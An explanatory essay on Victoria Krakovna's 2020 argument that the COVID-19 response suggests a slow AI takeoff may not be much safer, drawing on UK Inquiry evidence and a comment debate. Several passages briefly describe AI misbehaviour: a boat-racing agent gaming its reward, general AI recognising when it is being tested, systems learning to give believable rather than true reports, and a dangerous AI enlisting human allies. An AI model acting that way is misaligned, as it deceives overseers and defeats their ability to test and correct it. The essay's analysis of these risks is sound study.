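# Victoria Krakovna on what the COVID-19 response implies for slow AI takeoff

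## What did Krakovna argue in 2020?

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* is a short essay that Victoria Krakovna wrote in the first half of 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading. She compares how governments and other institutions handled the virus with how they might handle advanced artificial intelligence if it arrives gradually. Many people who study the risks of AI expect a gradual arrival to be safer than a sudden one, because it would leave time to notice problems and fix them. Krakovna argues that the world also had time and warnings in the pandemic, and that most institutions used them poorly.

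Victoria Krakovna is a research scientist in AI safety at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to her profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit she co-founded. She published the essay on her blog and cross-posted it to LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers discuss their work. It was out by 18 June 2020, when the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest by the researcher Rohin Shah, summarized it. At the top of the essay, she labelled it "fairly speculative" and asked for feedback.

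### How fast is "slow"?

In this literature, "takeoff" means AI's shift from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In a fast takeoff, very powerful AI appears suddenly in a world that earlier AI has changed little. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems transform the economy first, so people have already lived through large changes by the time anyone builds general AI, which can do most of the intellectual work that people can.

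Krakovna takes her definition of slow takeoff from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend). In February 2018, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four years must end before the one year begins. If the periods could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which a growing economy doubles is also part of a four-year period in which it at least doubles.

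Output that grows at a yearly rate *g* doubles in *T* years when (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output has recently grown at roughly 3% a year, which adds up to about 13% over four years. In Christiano's slow takeoff, output doubles in four years, and a still faster phase follows. So even in the "slow" scenario, the world economy grows about six times as fast as it does now, well before AI reaches its full effect.

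There are few historical cases of anything faster by this measure. For *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for periods in which output doubled in n years without having doubled earlier in 4n years. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff on these figures.

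Other writers use "slow" differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. A transition that took a few years could be slow for Christiano and moderate for Bostrom, so a reader who applies Bostrom's definition to Krakovna's essay will imagine far more time than her definition guarantees. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares slow takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous from one millimetre to the next, but which nobody would want to ski down. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model Alexander was reviewing, considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer. He predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by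 economic value, to all of them.

### The argument in steps

Christiano had already argued that a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one but not necessarily easier to manage, because it requires large-scale coordination. Krakovna set out to expand on that point. She does not number her premises, but her argument is roughly as follows.

Krakovna's first premise is that slow takeoff has three advantages over fast takeoff: institutions can learn from experience with weaker AI, respond to warning signs, and agree in time that the danger is serious.

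Premise 2: The COVID-19 pandemic gave institutions the same three opportunities.

Premise 3: Most of the world's institutions did not take them.

Premise 4 (unstated): Unless they improve, institutions that waste such opportunities when the danger is familiar will probably also waste them when the danger is AI.

Krakovna concluded that unless institutions improve before general AI arrives, we should not expect a slow takeoff to turn out well by default, and it may not be much safer than a fast one.

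Krakovna opens with the common view that slow takeoff is safer. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, also says that people generally hold this view. The post argues that the advantage is not clear-cut, but that slow takeoff is still more likely, on the whole, to end well.

Krakovna concludes that slow takeoff has no good default outcome. She is more tentative in comparing it with fast takeoff, writing only that it is "not clear to me" that slow takeoff would be much safer. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one. She wants to remove a reason for comfort, but she does not say that slow takeoff is worse or give a probability of catastrophe in either case.

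### The three parallels

In Krakovna's comparison, SARS, the coronavirus disease that broke out in 2002, represents the earlier and weaker threat. It never spread across the world as COVID-19 did. She grants that institutions learned some useful lessons from SARS, but argues that they failed to apply them to a new virus with somewhat different properties. Her examples of those properties are asymptomatic transmission and, more questionably, higher virulence. Asymptomatic transmission makes checking travellers for fever less useful, because the checks miss people who spread the disease while they feel fine.

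For AI, the counterpart of SARS is trouble with systems less advanced than general AI. A slow takeoff would provide many such problems to learn from, but general AI may differ from earlier systems in ways that make the old remedies hard to apply. Krakovna does not say what the difference might be. One possibility is that general AI could recognise when it is being tested, so a safety test that worked on weaker systems might fail. When Shah summarised her essay in the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote of a failure to generalise from narrow systems to more general ones, and Krakovna objected to the word "narrow". She meant to include the increasingly general systems that people are likely to encounter before general AI, not only narrow tools such as chess programs.

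Krakovna's argument about warning signs starts well before 2020, as experts had warned for many years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely, but most governments had not stocked up on medical supplies. Western countries then had at least another month to buy protective equipment and expand testing capacity while the epidemic was spreading in China. Most did not use that time to prepare, though Krakovna notes that governments varied a great deal.

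Krakovna then argued from an easier case, pandemics, to a harder one, AI. Pandemics were a widely recognised risk with tangible consequences, and the precautions she had in mind were cheap. If governments neglect even those precautions, that is "not a good sign" for a risk that is less tangible and less well understood. General AI has caused no earlier disaster of the same kind, and experts disagree about what the danger is, let alone how governments should prepare for it. Her argument requires only that AI be the harder case overall. Most of her critics later questioned whether it is harder in every respect that matters, or easier in some.

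Consensus also came late. In March 2020, people were still calling the virus "overblown" and "just like the flu", so anyone who wanted to respond in time had to act before there was general agreement and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna expects the same with AI. She finds it ironic that people who dismiss the risk seem prudent while those who want early precautions seem to be panicking, since taking precautions is ordinarily the cautious thing to do.

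She adds that AI has its own difficulty, the "moving goalposts" effect. People name a feat as the mark of real AI, and once a machine performs it, they decide it never required real intelligence. Krakovna thinks this could go on indefinitely as companies deploy increasingly capable systems. If so, the steady advances of a slow takeoff would not bring people closer to agreement, because they would dismiss each advance as it came.

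Such dismissals are sometimes reasonable, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He wrote that the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Some had expected that a computer would need real progress towards general AI to win the world chess championship, but IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, mainly showed that a machine could play superb chess without techniques that generalise. By contrast, Yudkowsky took the later success of DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go as evidence that existing methods would get closer to generality than he had thought. But anyone could still argue in public that Go had merely turned out to be easy, and nobody could immediately refute them.

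### The missing fire alarm

Krakovna's last point about consensus rests on the main thesis of Yudkowsky's essay. He starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reacted 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees calm faces, and concludes that all is well.

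Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm breaks this deadlock by creating common knowledge, meaning that everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it too. People can then walk out without looking foolish, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. A fire alarm for general AI would be an event that made it acceptable for everyone at once to treat the danger as real. Yudkowsky predicts that no such event will come before general AI itself. He says there will be smoke, but people will always be able to argue about it.

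Yudkowsky bases part of his case on history. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky reasons that if the people closest to an invention can misjudge it that badly, the public is unlikely to agree on the signs in advance.

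Krakovna expects the "no fire alarm" hypothesis to hold even in a slow takeoff, where years of economic upheaval might seem hard to ignore. People might adapt to each change and continue to regard the risks of general AI as exaggerated until it was too late to address them. She compares this to the early months of 2020, when people still called the threat of COVID-19 "overblown" as the evidence for it grew.

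Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but disputed the half about alarms. She pointed out that real fire alarms often fail to get people moving. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room while an actual alarm rang. In another experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. Grace tentatively accepts that the fear of looking fearful makes people less cautious in company, but not that it paralyses them until a signal comes. She argues that people escape most dangers without such a signal, as evidence accumulates, discussion escalates, and a few brave individuals speak up early, which makes it less embarrassing for others to do the same.

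The difference matters a good deal for Krakovna's argument. If Yudkowsky is right, extra years before general AI will do little to build consensus, because people will remain about as uncertain as before. Grace thinks concern does grow, though more slowly than it should, so a longer takeoff gives it more time to build. She concedes that this process isn't obviously up to the challenge of AI, but she thinks people can improve it, and that looking for ways to do so is a better use of effort than lamenting the lack of an alarm.

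### Could slow takeoff repair the institutions?

Krakovna's conclusion applies only if institutions fail to improve in time, and she considers how they might improve. A slow takeoff would change the world so much that it could change institutions too, and those unable to keep up might be replaced by more competent ones. In a reply to a reader, she added that people might use AI that is powerful but not yet fully general to make institutions work better.

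Krakovna argued that old institutions could fail faster than anyone builds new ones, leaving an increasingly chaotic world less able to coordinate just when it needed to coordinate more. She also thought it unclear how well AI could help improve institutions, given how hard they are to improve at all. Yudkowsky had argued more bluntly in 2017, in his "law of continued failure," that a system incompetent enough to fail massively and obviously will not suddenly become competent at the next shock. Krakovna leaves open that institutions may improve, but she wants more competent ones in place by the time general AI arrives and does not count on the takeoff itself to produce them.

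## Was the pandemic a case of ignored warnings?

Krakovna wrote her essay during the first wave, before anyone had investigated the response. There is now much better evidence on two of her premises, that the pandemic gave institutions three good opportunities and that most institutions wasted them. The fullest official record comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel ministers and officials to hand over documents and testify. Few countries have set up anything like it. Its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, had published five reports by July 2026. They show in detail how one badly hit country failed, but only comparisons with other countries can show how typical that failure was.

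### Who learned from SARS?

Krakovna wrote that the lessons of SARS did not carry over to the new virus, but in parts of East Asia they did. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, South Korea built spare isolation capacity and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*. When COVID-19 arrived in January 2020, South Korea could find and isolate carriers almost at once. Taiwan had drawn similar lessons from SARS. It identified possibly exposed people within a few days, made them quarantine, and restricted international travel early. An expert comment on the Inquiry's findings, published by LSHTM, a London school of public health, also lists Singapore, Japan and Hong Kong among the places better prepared because of SARS and MERS.

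British officials knew about these measures. The Department of Health had begun to study how East Asian countries used quarantine, but it put the work on hold in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise". Christopher Wormald, then the department's most senior civil servant, told the Inquiry that the key difference was South Korea's ability to contain much larger outbreaks. Britain had planned to test and trace a few hundred people at most.

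Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, tested whether the pattern holds more widely. They first looked at Google searches outside mainland China between 20 and 31 January 2020, when most countries had no COVID-19 cases. People searched for "SARS" twice as much in the 28 countries and territories that had recorded SARS cases as in the 150 that had not. In the ten where SARS had killed people, they searched for it five times as much as elsewhere.

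The researchers then followed 142 countries to see how soon each government took six measures, such as closing all schools, as its own case numbers rose. Rising cases were generally associated with faster action, but the association was stronger in countries with SARS deaths. The difference ranged from 65% stronger for cancelling public events to 195% stronger for closing workplaces. These percentages compare statistical associations, so they don't show how many days sooner a government acted.

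Ru and colleagues controlled for continent and for trade with China, and they found the same pattern among non-Asian countries. This addresses the objection that most places with SARS deaths are near China and would have been alert anyway. Their evidence on cases and deaths is weaker. From 11 March, countries without SARS deaths had 59% more cases per head and 25% higher mortality rates, but countries differ in many other ways, and the paper came out in June 2020, when most of the pandemic was still to come. A later comparison, *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries*, also found that countries with SARS experience did better.

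So Krakovna's claim about learning is too broad. Some institutions were able to apply lessons from SARS to COVID-19, even though the two viruses behaved differently, and most of those institutions had suffered from SARS. Britain, by contrast, had four SARS cases and no deaths. Most countries had no cases and could learn only from others' experience.

### Was COVID-19 more virulent?

Krakovna lists "higher virulence" among the ways COVID-19 differed from earlier pathogens. If virulence means how severe a disease is for those who catch it, COVID-19 was in fact less virulent. The figures below come from a table in the same Inquiry report by Hallett (2024).

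| Disease | Deaths worldwide | Share who died | Did infection without symptoms spread widely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 774 | 9.6% of known cases | No |
| MERS | 866 | 34.3% of known cases | Not at first, but reports grew |
| COVID-19 | about 22 million | 0.67–1.18% of infections | Yes |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Doctors miss many mild infections, so a share of known cases makes a disease look deadlier than a share of all infections does. But the gap is too large for that to explain it. By March 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 774 million confirmed COVID-19 cases and just over 7 million deaths, which is about 0.9% of known cases, a tenth of the SARS figure. (Vaccines had brought that share down by then.)

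COVID-19 killed far more people than SARS because it spread far more easily, including from people who felt well. The correction doesn't weaken Krakovna's argument and arguably strengthens it, since a threat that was milder in each case did much more damage overall. It also makes the failure harder to excuse. Silent spread was new compared with SARS, but influenza had also spread this way in 1918, 1957 and 1968, and planners knew about those pandemics.

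### January to March 2020

Krakovna says that Western countries had at least a month of warning. The dates show that she was, if anything, generous to them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | China has 27 recorded cases |
| 13 January 2020 | Thailand reports the first case outside China |
| 20 January | The epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan confirms on Chinese television that the virus passes between people |
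| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan and nearby cities |
| 31 January | Fewer than 150 people outside mainland China have a confirmed infection |
| 11 March | WHO declares a pandemic |
| 16 March | Britain advises people to keep their distance and isolate if ill |
| 23 March | Britain orders people to stay at home |

Britain locked down 60 days after Wuhan. Hallett's *Module 2 Report* called February 2020 "a lost month" and the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late". The prime minister, Boris Johnson, first chaired a meeting of the government's crisis committee on the virus on 2 March, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. On 14 March his advisers were still working out a new strategy on whiteboards in Downing Street, which appear in photographs in the BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. The Independent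 Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international review set up by WHO, concluded in 2021 that too many countries had spent February 2020 waiting to see what would happen.

Hallett concluded from modelling that if the lockdown had come one week earlier, England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020, a reduction of 48%. This is a counterfactual estimate, and the way Hallett presented it is in dispute. In February 2026, the head of the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry about its modelling, according to the Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page. Hallett's finding that the governments had clear warnings and acted late does not depend on the exact number.

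### Stockpiles and testing

Krakovna's account needs more correction on medical supplies. She writes that most governments had not stocked up, despite years of warnings. Britain had stocked up for influenza, but then let much of the stock expire. Hallett (2026) found in *Module 5 Report* that planners meant the stockpile to last one 15-week wave and to protect only hospital staff treating patients with symptoms. In January 2020 England held 3.8 million masks, of which officials expected 1.3 million to be usable by April. In June 2019 an expert committee had recommended buying 20 million gowns, but England, Scotland and Wales had none in the stockpile until February 2020.

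Officials did act on the warning from China. On 31 January they activated contracts that obliged suppliers to refill the stockpile at short notice. The suppliers failed to deliver, because most of the world's production was in China and every government was trying to buy the same goods. A government that saw the danger in February could still have planned its restrictions and expanded its laboratories, but it was already late to buy masks, which it could have bought cheaply in earlier years.

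Preparation would have been cheap only compared with what Britain spent during the pandemic. Hallett accepts that a testing system able to expand in an emergency would have needed significant investment. Britain had no such system and built one during the pandemic for more than £25 billion. It also spent £14.9 billion on protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of that.

The clearest ignored warning came from the British government. In October 2016, more than 950 officials and others took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. It found that the country's plans were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". When the responsible committee of ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017, nobody mentioned that conclusion, and the committee never met again. A board of officials took over the work, but it held no meetings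 between November 2018 and November 2019. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry noted that Cygnus had also tested the wrong thing, because it began in the seventh week of the simulated outbreak and so nobody practised stopping the disease from spreading.

Britain's reputation did not reflect any of this. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics, placing the United States first and the United Kingdom second. About a million Americans went on to die of COVID-19, and the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving the disease by June 2023. A high score clearly did not guarantee a good response, though the ranking's failure in these two cases does not prove that it was useless for the other 193 countries.

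### From "just like the flu" to masks

Krakovna's third parallel concerns consensus, and the search data support her on timing. Ru and colleagues found that people in countries without SARS experience began to pay more attention only at the beginning of March, when the virus was spreading quickly outside China. Some hospital staff were also slow to take the virus seriously. Brenda Doherty, who lost her mother to COVID-19, told the Inquiry that when her family asked about the virus at the hospital, they heard that it would be "a flash in the pan and gone by the summer".

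The British government's trouble was somewhat different from the one Krakovna describes, where people could not agree that there was a problem. There was plenty of agreement in Whitehall, but much of it was on the false belief that Britain could cope. Ministers had an official worst-case scenario in which up to 80% of the population caught the virus and a great many died. They hesitated partly because their officials had assured them that the country was ready. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, had heard that Britain's preparations led the world, and he learned the real state of the stockpile only when he asked in February 2020. Hallett also blames "groupthink" among advisers, who had too little freedom to dissent.

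People who agreed that the virus was dangerous still disagreed about how it spread, and even those who had accepted the danger early could spend 2020 wiping down surfaces. On 28 March 2020, five days into the British lockdown, WHO told the public on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne. It did not advise governments to encourage general mask wearing until June. The argument went on for years. That's Health's *COVID-19 Inquiry Leaves Questions Over Britain’s Readiness for the Next Pandemic* (2026) reports that a coalition of health workers and scientists, the COVID-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance, welcomed the Inquiry's acknowledgement of airborne spread in March 2026, but complained that it gave little practical guidance for next time.

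### Krakovna's second look

After the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, Krakovna stood by the analogy in a comment under *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* and described new failures. Britain had been slow to lock down against the Alpha variant at the end of 2020 because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas". Canada and Britain had imposed travel bans in response to Omicron when it was already spreading inside their borders. Judging by the cleaning she saw in public buildings, there was still no consensus that people rarely caught the virus from surfaces.

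She also believed that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her "some hope" that institutions get better with practice, at least at handling the kinds of warnings they have seen before. She thought disasters with narrow AI might likewise teach institutions to respond better to later ones. She had given this possibility less weight in her original essay.

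The Inquiry's findings support her on Alpha. Hallett called the repeated mistakes of late 2020 "inexcusable", since by then the governments had better data, more testing and ample warning. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* describes an improved response to Delta, an earlier variant than the one Krakovna cites. When Delta emerged in March 2021, all four governments delayed their plans to lift restrictions so that vaccination could catch up. Omicron is a weaker example of improvement. Officials had repeatedly named a variant that could escape immunity as the biggest strategic risk, yet no government had a detailed plan for one. The UK had more than 30,000 deaths involving COVID-19 from November 2021 to June 2022. The Inquiry concluded that the result would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants or the vaccines less effective.

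So the British governments did learn, but it took them about a year and two deadly waves, and they were partly lucky. They also did extremely well at getting vaccination started. In December 2020, after Krakovna wrote, the UK became the first country to approve a COVID-19 vaccine and begin a vaccination programme.

### Gain-of-function research

In the same comment, Krakovna also discussed gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Critics fear that some of these experiments could create a pandemic virus. The origin of COVID-19 is unsettled, but the virus may have escaped from a laboratory. Krakovna argued that this possibility was a warning about such research, and she knew of no significant new initiative to ban it.

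At a Brookings Institution event on 30 April 2025, Senator Gary Peters said that the United States remained unprepared for another pandemic (transcript published as *Building Resilience*, 2025). He had led a 2022 report with 17 recommendations on biosecurity and pandemic response. He said six or seven were under way and none was complete.

Five days after that event, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also required agencies to suspend any such research they funded in the United States until officials had written a stricter policy, which was due within 120 days. A US policy on high-risk life sciences research followed in July 2026, fourteen months after the order.

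The international response has been slower and has a different aim. WHO member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it does not ban gain-of-function research. Countries could not sign it until they had negotiated an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines developed from them, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

Krakovna's observation was fair when she made it but is now out of date for the United States. Even there, the main response took more than five years and worked through government funding, so it does little to constrain privately funded laboratories.

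### How far does "most institutions" hold?

Her second premise, that the pandemic gave institutions the same three opportunities as a slow takeoff would, is well supported for warning signs but less so for learning, because most countries had no SARS outbreak of their own to learn from. Her third premise, that most institutions wasted their opportunities, is probably true of Western governments in early 2020. But nobody has counted institutions to show that it is true of "most of the world's institutions," and the detailed evidence comes largely from one country that did badly.

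Taiwan and South Korea did better than most countries, though they faced the same virus in the same weeks with much the same information. In the autumn of 2020, Scotland used quick local restrictions and avoided the national lockdown that England needed. These cases show that governments elsewhere could have done better with what they knew. They also weaken Krakovna's unstated fourth premise, that institutions which waste such chances with a familiar danger will probably waste them with AI. The pandemic supports a narrower premise, that institutions tend to waste warnings about a danger until it has hurt them, and that some then improve. If that is right, a slow takeoff helps most where weaker AI does visible harm early enough for institutions to change before general AI arrives.

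## Is a pandemic a good model of slow AI takeoff?

The comments on Krakovna's essay, about thirty in all, debated whether governments' failure in early 2020 is evidence about AI, and few defended the governments. Rohin Shah made the fullest case that it is weak evidence. He agreed that the response was worse than it could have been, but in the Alignment Newsletter he gave three differences that weaken the comparison: the pandemic brought many novel problems, people will have longer to make decisions about AI, and they can prevent AI failures from arising, which is not really possible with pandemics.

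### Were the problems new?

Shah blamed part of the failure on inexperience. In earlier epidemics, a country that ran out of masks could buy them from one without an outbreak, but in 2020 every country ran short at once. The influenza pandemic of 1918 was too long ago for its lessons to help much. He expected inexperience to be less of a problem with AI. More powerful misaligned systems would do more damage and be harder to stop, but he thought the underlying causes of misalignment would change little, so researchers could find and fix them in weaker systems.

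Raemon, a LessWrong writer, found this very surprising, since AI on that scale, unlike pandemics, is unprecedented. Shah agreed that powerful AI would bring more surprises than COVID-19, counting from the present. But he meant surprises to people living about two years before the "point of no return", which might be the release of the system that eventually causes extinction. By then they would have long experience with similar systems, and few of the causes of misalignment would surprise them.

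Raemon also denied that novelty explained what went wrong in 2020, and listed problems that people already understood but handled badly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had hampered the expansion of testing. Hospitals had not started to reuse protective equipment, although they would clearly have to within a month. Governments had delayed lockdowns for three weeks when simple arithmetic showed that they needed to hurry. Raemon also listed misleading statements from American and international health agencies, and news coverage that played down the risk.

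This persuaded Shah, who added a note to his comment saying that the world had failed even at known problems, so novelty did not explain the failure. He kept his other two objections.

Krakovna made a similar point about protective equipment, arguing that anyone who expected a global respiratory pandemic could have predicted the shortage. She asked Shah for other examples of new problems. He mentioned worries about food supplies and the first long stay-at-home orders in most of the United States, where officials had to work out what to include and how strict to be. Otherwise, he expected surprises because life had changed so much since earlier epidemics. The failure of Britain's emergency supply contracts supports Krakovna's argument, since a planner should expect every government to want the same goods in a worldwide epidemic.

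The pandemic cannot test the other half of Shah's claim, that the causes of misalignment will stay the same as AI grows stronger. In the same issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah summarised an argument by Paul Christiano that gives one reason to doubt it. Developers can train a system only on answers that they can check in some way. For example, they can check a prediction of what a person will say, but not a report of what she is thinking. If they train a system to give such reports anyway, it may learn to produce whatever people find most believable. A weak system has little information that its developers cannot check, so this problem might become serious only in strong systems. Shah considered the idea important but "deceptively hard to reason about".

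### What counts as having met a problem before?

Another commenter gave an example of a problem that weak systems did not seem to have had. Suppose an AI system has learned to value humans and then discovers that the world consists of atoms, with no basic ingredient called "human". It is not obvious what the system would then value. The commenter thought people should expect doom if they can solve such problems only after encountering them. Shah replied that humans have been through the same change in their picture of the world, and that an AI system would go through it before becoming as general as a human. Either the change would turn out to be harmless, or researchers would notice the trouble in a less general system.

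But the two disagreed about what counts as encountering a problem. Shah gave the well-known example of an AI system trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Researchers rewarded the system for its score, and the boat learned to circle and collect turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. On the narrowest reading, the researchers encountered a fault in one training method, with particular settings, on one level of one game. Solving that would not prevent any other problem, and Shah agreed that people should expect doom on this reading. On the broadest reading, they encountered the problem that AI systems are sometimes not beneficial to humans, and solving that would mean solving alignment almost by definition. Shah did not know how to take the disagreement further.

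The response to SARS suggests that the answer depends partly on the institution. South Korea and Taiwan drew broad lessons from earlier coronavirus outbreaks, whereas Britain kept planning for influenza. So even if Shah is right that weak systems will reveal every cause of misalignment, developers and regulators have to draw broad enough lessons from them.

### Does more time help?

Shah estimated that most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was probably too slow for a virus, but he expected institutions to have several years to make the relevant decisions in a slow takeoff. On the other hand, he said, a pandemic puts governments into crisis mode and speeds up their decisions, while AI may never produce a comparable moment. Warning signs might lead to some action on AI but none against the risk of extinction.

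The drawback seems to deserve more weight than he gave it. Britain did little in the three years between Exercise Cygnus and its first COVID-19 cases, but closed much of the country within weeks once hospitals were about to fill. Extra years help less if people act mainly when a deadline is near.

Shah and Raemon also disagreed about how competent the decision-makers would be. Raemon expected failures that differed from those of 2020 but had similar causes. A regulator, or a department inside a large company, might apply the one tool it knows to justify its existence. The armed forces might try to take over a project. Two years before the decisive change, several companies would have similar technology. Some would be as careful as New Zealand or Singapore had been with the virus, while others would lack the political will.

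Shah thought institutions might well adopt terrible policies, notice that they were terrible and fix them. Raemon's picture did not match Shah's impression of the people who work on AI governance, and Shah distrusted explanations that require a small group of full-time workers to be very irrational by their own standards. He was willing to defend the claim that the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff is below 80%, and probably below 50%. He reasoned that people could coordinate not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible. These figures are upper limits, not his best estimates, but they are compatible with a great deal of institutional failure.

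Raemon mentions New Zealand, which could protect its own people from the virus while other countries failed. AI differs in a way that favours the pessimists, because a careful AI company cannot protect its customers, or anyone else, from a powerful system that a careless competitor releases.

### Prevention and preparation

Shah's last objection was that alignment researchers hope to prevent failures in powerful systems by learning from weaker ones. He would be pessimistic too if the plan were to wait for a powerful system to fail and then mobilise institutions. He argued that the fair comparison is with what governments could have done about an unknown future pandemic, given what they knew before COVID-19.

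Krakovna answered that people can prevent pandemics as well, by reducing contact with wild animals that carry dangerous viruses and by improving laboratory security. Shah accepted that such steps make pandemics less likely but doubted that they could eliminate the risk with current technology. He added that he had summarised his point badly, and had meant that it was unclear whether civilisation had done a particularly poor job of prevention, given what people knew before 2020.

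Later evidence counters Shah's objection as far as preparation is concerned, because Britain was wrong, even by the standards of the time, to neglect its stockpile and the findings of Exercise Cygnus. But stockpiles and laboratories limit the damage after an outbreak begins, and Shah was asking about stopping the outbreak. The pandemic is much better evidence about readiness than about prevention, so his objection still holds for prevention.

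### Did the virus resemble a fast takeoff?

Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thought Krakovna should have compared the pandemic to a fast takeoff. He argued that the virus appeared suddenly in a world that was not thinking about it, as a very powerful system would in that scenario.

He also expected the effects of AI to be as obvious as those of cars to anyone who goes outside, because AI would be doing a large share of economic work before the most dramatic changes began. The effects of COVID-19 were less obvious. It took months of careful data analysis to establish that it was worse than seasonal flu, most people did not see it affecting everyone around them, and it mainly killed old people, whose deaths tend to cause less alarm.

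Ben Pace replied that the world had seen plenty of warnings, including swine flu, bird flu and Ebola, and that prominent people such as Bill Gates had been raising the alarm. A comparison to fast takeoff would work best in a world that had never experienced this kind of epidemic.

Barnett and Pace were partly talking about different things. A post by Aryeh Englander, which Shah summarised in the same Alignment Newsletter, distinguishes between a sharp break from the previous trend, a high rate of progress, and a short amount of calendar time. Barnett noted that COVID-19 was a sharp break in the severity of recent epidemics, while Pace noted that it came after many years of warnings.

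Krakovna agreed with Pace, and she refined her argument in her reply to Barnett. Her draft had first compared the pandemic to a "medium" takeoff, which lasts months, but she later decided that a slow takeoff was a better match. In her reply, she said that what governments did in 2020, once the threat was apparent, is most relevant to a medium takeoff, while how ready they were before 2020 is most relevant to a slow one.

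This division weakens part of her original essay. The wasted month of February 2020 and the people still comparing the virus to flu in March are evidence about a takeoff over months. The empty stockpiles and neglected rehearsals, which matter most for her conclusion, are evidence about a slow takeoff.

She also conceded that she was "not very confident in this analogy overall" and that AI systems would probably improve more gradually than epidemics worsen, which she called a reason for optimism. But she did not think that obvious economic effects would make people expect much more powerful AI. The pandemic had shown that people react badly to exponential trends. If every home had a general-purpose robot, she wrote, some owners would take the risks of general AI more seriously, while others would point out that their own robot was not trying to take over the world.

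The second group would use a safe system as evidence about a more capable one, so familiarity with AI could reassure people about a danger they had not yet encountered. Krakovna expected the proportion of people who took the risks seriously to rise steadily, without widespread consensus until late. That expectation is closer to Katja Grace's picture of slowly growing concern than to Krakovna's own essay.

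### Was Krakovna too optimistic?

Some commenters thought Krakovna was not pessimistic enough. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, predicted that AI risk would become a partisan issue and that a dangerous AI system would easily find human allies to obstruct any effective response. He concluded that competent institutions would require large reforms to democratic politics. So many people already know that politics works badly, he reasoned, that somebody would have made the easy repairs by now. He was "just pessimistic", whereas Krakovna's pessimism was conditional on institutions failing to improve.

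Krakovna called the pandemic response a "minor update" to her assessment of AI risk because it was only mildly surprising given her existing view of institutional competence. Dai had also been pessimistic and said that the pandemic mainly filled in the details. Someone who had trusted governments to act on clear warnings should change their mind more than Krakovna and Dai did.

Another objection, which does not depend on the pandemic, is that slow takeoff could be worse than fast takeoff. Making an AI system safe probably makes it less capable. In a fast takeoff, the first powerful system, if it is aligned, may be far enough ahead to stop dangerous rivals from appearing. In a slow takeoff, its lead is smaller, and it has to compete with unaligned systems that have not lost capability to safety measures. Institutions would have to prevent those systems or shut them down quickly until the aligned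 ones get ahead.

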